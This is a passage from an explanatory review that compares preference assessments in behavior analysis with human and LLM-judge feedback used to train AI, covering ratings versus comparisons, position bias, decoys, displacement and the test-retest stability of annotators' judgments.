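Kharyal and colleagues' R4 method uses this order to train a reward model. It takes one clip from each class, ranks the clips by the reward model's current estimates, and adjusts the model to bring that ranking closer to the person's. In four of six simulated robot tasks, R4 achieved higher final rewards than every competing method, including three that learn from comparisons. But the simulated ratings came directly from each task's true reward, and real people are less consistent.

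The researchers also tested R4 with eight people, who each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two robot tasks. The participants found the work easy, rating its overall demands at about 2 out of 7. R4 trained robots better than an older rating-based method did. But nobody in this study made comparisons, so it can't show whether ratings or comparisons work better with real people.

Participants chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from four to twelve. A rating of 3 therefore meant different things for different people, a problem that comparisons avoid. R4 also uses only the order of the classes, so it learns that a "bad" clip is worse than a "neutral" one, but not that the bad clip is unacceptable.

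### Reading and listening

A rating gap of the same size can mean different things depending on whether people read or hear the answers. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, had 94 people either read or listen to pairs of AI answers to 100 prompts. Participants rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or called a tie.

When readers chose a winner, they had rated the two answers 42 points apart on average, compared with 28 points for listeners. The median gaps were 34 points for readers and 20 for listeners, so a developer who treated every gap under 30 points as a tie would discard more than half of the listeners' choices but fewer than half of the readers'.

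The two groups' average ratings favored the same answer on only 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. The groups agreed more often when the rating gaps were larger, so some of the mismatch probably came from close pairs. They disagreed more often on prompts that made sense only with the earlier conversation (68%) than on self-contained ones (35%). For speech, it seems safer to collect new judgments than to reuse those made about text.

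### Ties, added ratings and reference items

An "equal" option is the simplest way to avoid forcing judges to pick a winner, but it helps only if they use it. The models in Tripathi's study rarely did, even when a tie was correct. People seem to use it more often. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30–40% of votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets were draws.

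Those draws reflected the questions more than the models. A draw was 37% more likely on very easy questions, and 35% more likely on those with highly objective answers. Models with similar overall ratings drew about as often as most pairs with very different ratings. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later votes. So even when a draw is an accurate verdict on two answers, it can be poor evidence that the models are equally capable.

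Developers also need a training method that can use ties. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" judgments before training their reward model because the standard formula doesn't allow for them. Zhao and colleagues used an extension of Bradley–Terry that includes ties.

A single "equal" button still combines pairs where both options are good with pairs where both are bad. A separate "neither is acceptable" button would distinguish them, much as the blank card in Newman's study let the boys turn down every interaction offered. The distinction matters because the winner of a comparison may be useless and the loser may still be good. The extra button would add little work, although annotators would need a shared idea of what counts as acceptable.

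Another remedy is to collect an absolute rating alongside each comparison, as Broukhim and colleagues did. The ratings can show that the chosen answer scored only 20 out of 100, or that the person rated both answers almost equally. But rating both answers takes extra time, and people may choose whichever answer they have just rated higher, so the comparison may add less information than it appears to.

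Zhao and colleagues collected the two kinds of judgment separately and relied on ratings only for anchor paintings, those on which the experts' ratings closely agreed. They first used comparisons to estimate each painting's quality, *q*, and then converted it to a score, *s*, from 1 to 5:

*s* = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(*aq* + *b*)))

They chose *a* and *b* to bring the anchors' scores close to their average ratings. The comparisons mostly determine the order of the paintings, and the anchors determine what counts as a 2 or a 4. The researchers estimated *q* in two ways, and the two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points with anchors and 0.28 without them. This shows that the scores don't depend much on the calculation. It doesn't show that the experts were right, because both calculations used the same judgments and anchors. For a developer, rating a few well-chosen anchors could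 take much less work than rating every answer.

A third way to put options on a common scale is to compare each one with the same neutral reference item. In the earlier example, juice and crackers had approach rates of 99% and 95%. Each offered separately against an item that scores 4, they would win 73% and 27% of the time. Against an item that scores 8, they would win only 5% and 1% of the time, and the difference would again be hard to see.

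Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, found this pattern when they compared 22 language models on 750 prompts. They ranked the models using all 231 possible pairs, then tested how well they could recover that ranking by comparing every model with a single reference model. With one LLM judge, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of .96 when the reference was a middling model and .82 when it was the strongest. The strongest model beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons on those prompts didn't help rank the others.

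The best reference for ranking options may be a bad one for deciding whether any of them is acceptable, and vice versa. Newman's blank card, for example, couldn't show which interaction was best. A developer who wants to do both might need two references, one of average quality and one that is barely acceptable. Neither would remove the problem of style, because an assertive answer would probably have an unfair advantage over a plainly worded reference too.

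## Effects of position and of the other options shown

A confident tone at least partly explains why an option is chosen. Choices can also depend on things outside the option itself, such as whether it is on the left and which other options are shown.

### People who choose by side

Some people in paired-choice assessments take whichever item is on their preferred side. All five participants in *Elimination of Position-Biased Responding in Individuals with Autism and Intellectual Disabilities* (Bourret, Iwata and colleagues, 2012) did this at first. If staff show every pair twice and swap the sides, a person who always reaches left gives every item a score of 50%, so the bias is easy to spot. If staff show each pair only once, that person's scores depend on where staff put the items. An item that was always on the left would score 100% and look like a strong favorite.

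Bourret and colleagues tried to train people out of choosing by side. One of the two options in each training trial was already known to be worse, so a person who kept choosing by side would often end up with it. Three of the five people stopped choosing by side. Changing the size of the rewards to favor unbiased choices didn't help the other two, who stopped only when the researchers repeated each trial that the person got wrong. Repeating trials could also teach someone which item the analyst wants them to pick, so it seems safer to train with items that the assessment won't rank.

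Rodriguez and colleagues met a similar problem in 2024, when they tried to find out which token systems children preferred. In a token system, a child earns tokens and exchanges them for rewards. Each option led to a different arrangement, but the children picked in fixed patterns. According to the abstract of *Eliminating biased selections during concurrent-chains schedules*, which Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, the researchers switched to simpler outcomes that were easy to tell apart. They then varied how many times in a row a child had to take the option that led to a reward before choosing freely. This was enough to get five of the seven autistic children to choose by outcome. For the other two, the researchers also had to remove the schoolwork that came with the options. All seven kept choosing by outcome when the researchers went back to the original amount of exposure.

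Both studies suggest that some people choose by side because they haven't learned that their choice makes a difference. If so, annotators are at risk of doing the same, because someone who always clicks the left option usually gets the same next pair as someone who reads carefully.

Side bias is harder to measure in a row of items, since some are in the middle. Gutierrez Miranda (2021), in *Analysis of Positional Bias Within Multiple Stimulus Without Replacement Preference Assessments*, used videos of 19 autistic children, aged two to five, choosing from rows of eight items. The study measured bias as the difference between a child's left and right picks, divided by the number of trials. The average bias ranged from 13% toward the left to about 1% toward the right, depending on the kind of items and on which positions counted as the middle.

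These averages are small partly because left and right biases cancel out. With toys, under one scoring method, the average was 5%, but seven of 15 children had a bias of more than 20%, and one had a bias of 46%. Chance alone would have put about three children above 20%, so some of these biases are probably real. In six cases, the scoring method determined whether a child seemed to lean left or right.

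### Order effects in AI feedback

The figures for human annotators are hard to interpret. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that people preferred the second of two responses almost exactly 50% of the time. But if someone shuffled the responses after people had judged them, the figure would be about 50% regardless of any position bias. Even without shuffling, some annotators could favor the first response and others the second, and their biases could cancel out. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of how well models understand persuasion, the correct option was usually second in the examples people saw, so people who answered well would have seemed to favor the second option.

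LLM judges are easier to test because a developer can show the same pair in both orders without the first verdict affecting the second. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four language models summarize 200 science articles and four LLM judges compare the summaries. They kept the summaries close in length, since judges tend to prefer longer ones. When the judges had to name a winner, swapping the order changed the winner for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

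If a judge's inconsistency were random, it would pick the first summary in both orders about as often as the second. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders 52 times as often as the second. When the article came after the summaries, it picked the second in both orders 3.6 times as often as the first. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favored the summary next to the article. A developer who changes the prompt therefore needs to measure the bias again.

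Other studies also show large differences between judges. In *FiRE* (2026), swapping the order of two English-to-Chinese translations changed about a third of verdicts on average. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that order decided from 8% to 84% of items, with a median of 40%. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 794 cases in which Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second option in both orders, and one in which it picked the first in both. GPT-4o-mini also favored the second option in that study, but Yagubyan found that it favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

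Position matters much less in some settings. Twelve of the 15 models in *PerSo* chose the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. When models ranked five answers in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), each position held the top-ranked answer 18–22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Many of the judges in these studies are small or older models, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest current models.

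Position can also affect judgments of a single answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models scoring one answer against a rubric tended to prefer score options listed in particular positions. The order of the criteria also changed the scores. For most models, randomly reordering the score options a few times was enough to reduce the error caused by their order.

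Order should matter most when two options are about equally good. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found this when GPT-4 was the judge. Its position bias almost disappeared when one of the models it was comparing was much better than the other. In Zarei's study, the summaries in pairs where the choice changed with order were barely more similar to each other than those in the remaining pairs. But nearly all the summaries were close paraphrases of each other, so the study had few clearly different pairs for comparison.

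### Correcting for position

Developers can allow for position by adding a side term, *b*, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B + *sb*)))

Here *s* is 1 when A is on the favored side and −1 when it is on the other. Suppose A's true advantage is 0.5, so an unbiased person would choose it 62% of the time, and *b* is 2. A person with this bias would choose A 92% of the time when it is on the favored side and 18% when it is on the other. A developer who always put A on the favored side would estimate its advantage as 2.5, five times the true value. One who always put it on the other side would estimate −1.5 and conclude that B was better.

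If A appears equally often on each side, it wins 55% of comparisons overall. The developer now gets the direction of the preference right, but the usual formula turns 55% into an advantage of only 0.21. The developer can fix this by converting each side's win rate to log-odds before averaging. The two values are 2.5 and −1.5, and their average is 0.5, the true difference.

The table uses the same true advantage with other values of *b*. The last column compares how many judgments are needed to estimate the advantage with equal precision, when half the judgments come from each order and the developer includes side in the model.

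| *b* | A wins on favored side | A wins on other side | A wins overall | Advantage if side is ignored | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 0.50 | 1× |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.3× |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 0.21 | 2.5× |
| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 0.04 | 15× |

A bias of 2 is realistic. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first option in both orders 52 times as often as it picked the second in both. Under this formula, that ratio averages exp(2*b*), however good the options are, so DeepSeek-V3.1's *b* would be about 2.

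Shrunken estimates matter less if every comparison shrinks alike, because the options stay in the same order. But if careful annotators judge medical answers and careless ones judge recipes, the same real difference in quality will count for more in medicine than in cooking. Training on the shrunken scores would also change the model less than it should. In the example, if the model had been equally likely to write A or B, RLHF with the standard setting would make it write A 1.24 times as often as B, instead of 1.65 times.

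Another approach is to ask in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. This makes the opposite error and overstates the advantage. With *b* at 2, only 23% of verdicts would be kept, and A would win 73% of those, which implies an advantage of 1.0, twice the true value. Halving that figure gives the true value, provided the two verdicts are independent. They may not be if an annotator remembers the pair.

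A developer can estimate *b* without showing annotators each pair twice by shuffling the sides, recording where each answer appeared, and fitting a side term for each annotator along with the scores. *BayesJudge* estimates a position term for each LLM judge from swapped pairs. The estimates ranged from −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is almost no bias, to −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A negative number means that the judge favors the answer shown second. One term per judge or annotator may be too simple, since the bias can change with the prompt or as a human annotator tires.

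With some LLM judges, developers can read the probability of each verdict. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, used these probabilities in a method called Swap-Pair, which shows a judge every pair of images in both orders and adds the log-odds. They used it to pick the best of nine images for each prompt, then checked the picks against human ratings. On a scale where a random pick scores 0% and the best possible pick scores 100%, Swap-Pair scored 38%. A method that also used both orders but kept only the winner of each comparison scored 35%, and one that used a single order scored 31%. Swap-Pair also combines the results differently, so not all of its advantage comes from keeping the log-odds.

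No calculation can recover the preferences of someone who chooses purely by side. Option A wins every time on one side and never on the other, and any difference between the two options' scores fits those results equally well. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, so the procedure has to change, as it did for Bourret's participants. Zarei and colleagues let their judges answer "equal" and had them reflect on each criterion separately. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65% in every combination of judge and layout. This is encouraging, but a judge that always answered "equal" would also have been perfectly consistent.

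### When food displaces toys

A ranking also depends on what else is on the list. In *Displacement of Leisure Reinforcers by Food During Preference Assessments*, DeLeon, Iwata and Roscoe (1997) mixed foods with leisure items. Most people ranked a food first, even though lower-ranked leisure items could still work as reinforcers. The researchers called this displacement.

An item's score can fall a long way when it is compared with more preferred items, even if the person likes it as much as before. Suppose a girl's favorite toy is a slinky, but she always chooses food over toys. In a paired-choice assessment of six toys, the slinky wins all five of its comparisons and scores 100%. In an assessment of three foods and three toys, it beats only the other two toys and scores 40%. A teacher who sees only the second score might not offer her the slinky.

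Food doesn't always rank first. Foote (2019), in *An Evaluation of Preference Displacement in Individuals with Autism*, repeated the study with 25 autistic children aged two to five, and 14 of them ranked a leisure item first. In earlier replications that Foote describes, food came first for all four adults in one study, 10 of 12 people in another, and 17 of 26 autistic children in a third. Foote suggests that food was less attractive in the 2019 study because the children had snacks and lunch at the clinic and could earn food during lessons. In the study of 26 children, the leisure items included something with a screen, which may have made them more attractive relative to food.

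The amount on offer also affects choice. *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items* describes three preschoolers who each ranked three foods above every toy. The researchers then offered each child a choice between the top food and longer turns with the top toy. If the child chose food, the next trial started only when a turn with the toy would have ended, so choosing food didn't bring the next piece sooner.

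Abby and Joey always took the food when the toy came with 30 or 60 seconds of play, and always took the toy when it came with 90. They went back to food when the researchers returned to 60 seconds, and back to the toy at 90. Kyle kept choosing a quarter of a Starburst even over 90 seconds with a squishy ball. He switched to the ball when the researchers cut the candy to a sixteenth, though he left the school before they could confirm the result. Whether a child prefers food to toys therefore depends on how much food and how much play time are offered.

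### Independence from irrelevant alternatives

Plackett–Luce models assume that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is available, an assumption called independence from irrelevant alternatives, or Luce's choice axiom. If a child is twice as likely to choose a train as a puzzle when those are the only options, the child should still be twice as likely to choose the train when crackers are also available. The child may choose both toys less often, but both should fall by the same proportion.

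Displacement doesn't necessarily break this rule. Abby, Joey and Kyle each had the same favorite toy whether or not the list included food, as the rule predicts. The rule would fail if the crackers changed how the other items compared with each other. For example, a child who preferred the train to juice at the start may prefer juice after eating salty crackers. This is a particular risk in MSWO, where people eat or use each item before choosing the next.

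Near-duplicates break the rule in another way. Suppose half of a chatbot's users want detailed answers and half want brief ones, so a detailed answer, A, and a brief one, B, each get 50% of the votes. The developer then adds a third answer almost identical to A. Under Luce's axiom, each answer should now get a third of the votes. But the users who want brief answers still choose B, so it keeps its 50%, and the two detailed answers get about 25% each. Adding the third answer has changed the odds of B over A from 1:1 to 2:1.

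When two options are nearly alike, people can also compare them on the few details that differ. In *Emergence of Reinforcer Preference as a Function of Schedule Requirements*, two people with developmental disabilities could press either of two panels to earn different rewards. When the rewards were a food and a leisure item, neither person showed a clear preference, even when each reward took 20 presses. When both rewards were foods, a clear preference appeared as the requirement rose from one press to five or ten.

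Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a comparable pattern in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. When voters picked a winner between two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the models' scores predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% would become about 76%. The ratio was 1.26 for different sizes of the same model and 1.12 for other models from the same company. All three ratios are relative to unrelated models. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

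Voters also called more ties between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). When comparing versions of the same model, they seem to have either seen no difference or noticed one and agreed on which answer was better. Limited attention alone doesn't easily explain this, since people who struggle to tell two answers apart should choose between them less decisively. Allowing for similarity barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But a company that wants to know how often its new model beats its old one should look at votes between the two, because the gap between their scores understates the difference.

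Arena's votes can't test Luce's axiom directly because voters see only two answers at a time, so Bakshi and colleagues gave LLM judges sets of three. Across all prompts, a near-copy took votes mostly from the model it resembled, which shifted the log-odds by 0.10. This multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, whereas the odds doubled in the example of detailed and brief answers. Within individual prompts, the shift was even smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. Some of the effect probably comes from combining prompts that favor different kinds of answer.

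### Decoys

A decoy is an option that almost nobody chooses but that changes the choice between the others. Chang and colleagues tested whether decoys affect five AI models that judge images. They asked each model to pick the best of the three images that people had ranked highest for a prompt, then added a fourth image. The model had already rated this image clearly worse than the top two and had preferred both of them to it in direct comparisons. In one case, Qwen3-VL-32B confidently picked image A. After they added an image made for a different prompt, which the model had rated 1.1 out of 10, the model switched to image B.

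A judge might change its verdict after any small change to its input, so the researchers needed a baseline. For each set, they tried up to fifty different decoys, one at a time, and then fifty almost identical copies of a single decoy. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, in 40% of sets the winner depended on which decoy they added, and in 9% it depended on which copy they added. Across the five judges, the gap between these two rates was 22 to 31 percentage points.

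These figures show how often at least one of fifty decoys changed the result. A single decoy changed the winner about as often as a single copy or a plain gray square did, so the typical risk from one bad image is much lower than 40%. But a company that could submit many images to a contest might find one that helped its favorite, and a training program that compares thousands of groups will include some harmful combinations by chance.

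Averaging Qwen3-VL-32B's verdicts over different image orders still left a gap of 25 points. Showing the judge only two images at a time removed nearly all of the gap, because the decoy never appeared alongside both contenders.

The other options included can still affect which option comes first, depending on how a developer combines pairwise verdicts. Suppose the developer ranks options by number of wins, and a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Each has one win, and A comes first on a tiebreak. The developer then adds D, which beats A but loses to B and C. B and C now have two wins each, so A can no longer come first, even though the judge's verdicts on A, B and C haven't changed.

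Swap-Pair prevents this by first removing any image that loses to a rival which also beats everything that image beats. C beats D and also beats A, the only image D beats, so the method removes D and A wins again. With eight images, this takes 56 calls to the judge, instead of the one call needed to show all eight together. Behavior analysts who rank items by their percentage of wins face the same problem whenever someone's choices form a cycle, because adding a toy that never comes first can still change which toy does.

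## Whether people give the same answer again

Even if a developer balances the sides and shows the same options each time, a person may choose differently a week later. They may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or never had a preference. Test–retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again. A single figure for it can't distinguish these three explanations. Varying the time between the two occasions helps, and behavior analysts have used intervals from minutes to a year.

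### From one round to a year later

Butler and Graff (2021), in *Stability of Preference and Reinforcing Efficacy*, followed four people with developmental disabilities for a year. Every month they ran separate paired-choice assessments of food, leisure items and social interaction. They compared rankings from different months using rank correlations. The last column of the table shows the twelve-month correlation divided by the one-month correlation.

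| Kind of item | One month apart | Twelve months apart | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | .79 | .63 | .80 |
| Leisure items | .66 | .19 | .29 |
| Social interaction | .50 | .33 | .66 |

If measurement error alone explained the differences, the correlations would be about the same at both intervals. They were lower after a year for all three kinds of item, so some preferences probably changed. The ratio estimates how closely the true preferences at the start and end of the year were related, assuming that none changed within a month. By this estimate, leisure preferences changed a lot. Social preferences changed less, but the assessments measured them poorly even a month apart. The estimates are rough because one person's new favorite toy could considerably shift an average of four people.

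A teacher could probably use last month's ranking of snacks, but shouldn't rely on last year's ranking of toys. Food also produced the highest response rates for all four people when Butler and Graff tested the items as reinforcers.

The format affects stability too. According to the abstract that Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, Verriden and Roscoe repeated four formats with six people, five of them autistic and one with a brain injury. Paired-choice and MSWO gave the most consistent rankings. Rankings were less consistent with free-operant assessment and with response restriction, in which the analyst limits access to favorites so that the person turns to other items. The same people used all four formats, so differences between people can't explain this. In a free-operant session, chance may determine the order of the toys that a child mostly ignores. The older favorites still worked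 as reinforcers, so a change in ranking doesn't necessarily matter to a teacher.

MacNaul and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that repeated preference assessments at least a day apart. In the abstract of *A systematic review of research on stability of preference assessment outcomes* (2021), they conclude that preferences were most stable when the assessments used paired choices and when they were 8 to 30 days apart. The studies used different people and items, so they provide weaker evidence about format than a study that tested each format on the same people. Researchers also define stability differently, which makes these results hard to compare with those of Hanley and colleagues, who reported in 2006 that 80% of participants had stable preferences.

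Choices can vary even within one assessment. *An evaluation of preference stability within MSWO preference assessments* (2023) compared successive rounds from 40 assessments of 17 autistic children. Only 24 of the 40, or 60%, showed a stable pattern. Between rounds, a child can tire of a toy or fill up on crackers, though a lasting change of taste seems unlikely.

### Repeating comparisons of AI answers

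In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two AI answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs (68%). They did so in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better".

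It may sound as if people changed their minds about a third of the pairs. But suppose someone has a steady 80% chance of choosing answer A whenever they see a pair. They will choose A both times with probability 0.8², and B both times with probability 0.2²:

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

We would expect 68% agreement from people who always have an 80% chance of choosing one option over the other. By the same calculation, 74% agreement corresponds to a constant chance of about 85%, and 59% agreement to about 71%.

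Other explanations fit equally well. People might have firm preferences about 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Or they might have been certain on both days but changed their minds about 32% of the pairs. A Bradley–Terry model can represent a steady 80% tendency quite well. But if people were mostly guessing, the model would be training mostly on noise, and if they were changing their minds this quickly, the data would be out of date within days.

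Some of the mismatches may also have been mild. Participants could call two answers "about the same", and the researchers counted a match only when someone preferred the same answer both times, so a switch from "slightly better" to a tie seems to count as a mismatch, just like a complete reversal. The difference between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance, because it comes from only 75 comparisons by ten people.

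The researchers responded by using only the "much better" judgments to train and test their reward model. This gives cleaner data, but it discards some information. Someone who chooses the shorter answer 71% of the time has a weak preference for it, which is different from having no preference.

People can be more consistent when they judge something other than preference. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient test, since random ratings would pass it 52% of the time, but they would be very unlikely to pass it for every pair.

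### Why hard choices are less stable

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognize, the researchers shuffled which side each patient appeared on and the order of the details.

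The larger of the two studies had 52 participants. When nearly everyone favored the same patient, participants gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. When participants disagreed, they did so 86–88% of the time. Only five participants never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the three controversial comparisons, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. On one, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they gave their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate how highly that person would score each patient. Answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, with a correlation of .43 between stability and the difference in scores. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this, because a small random error can reverse a choice only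 when the scores are close. Someone with steady values can therefore still answer hard questions inconsistently.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, and more often on harder comparisons. These rates aren't directly comparable to the 32% mismatch for AI answers, because someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will give different answers on any two occasions 32% of the time. The least stable kidney decisions may therefore have been about as unstable as the judgments of AI answers.

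The researchers also tested whether people changed how they made decisions. They fitted a separate model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for new pairs of patients. The predictions matched less often when the sessions were further apart, although the correlation was weak (−.12).

Two models of the same person can make different predictions even if the person hasn't changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. Boerstler's team estimated the size of this effect by simulating people who followed a fixed rule perfectly. Predictions from models fitted to different sessions matched on about 89% of comparisons for the simulated people and 80–83% for the real participants. So more than half of the mismatch for real participants could arise without any change in how they decided. Random errors in their answers could account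 for some of the rest.

Instability also made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. In three of four tests, the error rate for the unstable group also increased as the models predicted later choices.

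Many of the people with steadier answers relied on fewer details about the patients in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to learn from the later answers if people had worked something out, and from the earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which happened, so developers need to ask people for their reasons.

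### Answers that people make up when asked

In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to the answers they gave when asked again. Many seemed to have no settled opinion. Researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. People may give one to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

A constructed preference is a judgment someone puts together when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. A person who judges a chatbot's neutral answer about a controversial celebrity may think about fairness on Monday and evasiveness on Thursday. Both judgments reflect something the person cares about, so they are more informative than a non-attitude, but they may not predict what the person will say next week.

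In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed data from 30 people who first said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks. They then made 210 choices about which of two snacks to eat at the end of the session. They chose the snack they had priced higher only 64% of the time.

The experiment repeated 60 of the pairs. People were more likely to make the same choice twice when fewer trials separated the repeats. If choices varied only because of constant random error, the number of trials in between wouldn't matter, so the snacks' values must have been changing during the session. Zylberberg and colleagues argue that people work out a snack's value as they decide, and that what they think of while deciding can affect later choices. For example, someone who sees French fries may notice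 a craving for salt and then favor salty snacks for a while.

People can even fail to notice when the option they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, then swapped the responses in 200 trials before asking for reasons. Some people justified the response they had rejected. Others didn't report the swap but gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it. A plausible reason is therefore weak evidence of a settled preference, though people who miss a swap may still have had a preference, since two unfamiliar texts are easy to mix up.

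### Testing AI feedback for missing preferences

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators' answers reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. The researchers studied the PRISM dataset, in which people rated AI responses, and the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They looked for very similar prompts rated by the same person and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by 15 points or more.

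In PluriHarms, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings (36%) were inconsistent. For PRISM, the paper gives a rate of 19.9% in its main results but 54.9% in an appendix that uses the same cutoffs. The higher figure fits better with the paper's estimate that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because similar prompts can deserve different ratings. Of the 135 inconsistent PRISM pairs with identical prompts, 70 had different AI responses. PluriHarms had only seven pairs of similar prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of them differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the amount of graphic detail requested.

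The other three PluriHarms pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that the two prompts in each pair asked for the same thing in different words. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

The average ratings of the two reactor requests were 80 and 65, so the wording seems to have shifted many people's ratings in the same direction. For two requests about finding flaws in software, the averages were 48 and 49, even though 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Averaging over enough annotators would cancel out these individual differences, but it would not remove the effect of wording on the reactor requests.

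Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person gave different ratings to the same response from the same model, and sorted them into four categories. One category, "measurement artifact", covers ratings that seem to come from confusion or inattention.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
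| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection, rated 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are in AI feedback, because the researchers included only cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points, leaving out people who rated consistently.

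The categories also depend heavily on the judgment of the researchers, who asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange. They decided that nobody could have one about a routine greeting, and therefore classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This is reasonable, but it isn't independent evidence that the raters had no preference. The person who rated the reply to "Hello" may have misused the scale or compared the reply with a better one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently and that they couldn't observe what people were thinking.

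### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict on what is harmful. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each person, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings varied about as much within the theme as in a random set. Most people's average ratio was below 1, so their ratings depended partly on the theme.

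For 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. The more consistent half also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. If the less consistent annotators had only made random errors, the two groups' averages should have been about the same.

But this ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it doesn't measure test–retest agreement. Suppose someone rates a question about how schools store grades as 5, and a request for a particular child's records as 95. Both ratings are sensible, but they make the person look inconsistent about privacy. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove people who distinguish between mild and serious requests, and keep people who rate everything on a theme as harmful.

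The 18.6% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline. The researchers simulated panels of only five annotators, and using a random half of the annotators would probably have changed some verdicts too. In an appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed with only the consistent half and 11 with only the inconsistent half, but they don't give the total. The result is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

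Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a large dataset or a better statistical model of noise may not resolve these inconsistencies, because averaging may not remove systematic effects and different problems need different remedies. A developer might discard guesses, rewrite a confusing question, and keep a judgment that depends on context but give it less weight. Their argument seems right even if the 18.6% figure is unreliable, because the reactor requests show how wording can shift a whole group's answers.

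Their argument that inattention doesn't explain the inconsistencies is less convincing. They point out that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording, but an annotator can pass an attention check and still skim individual items, such as a reply to "Hello".

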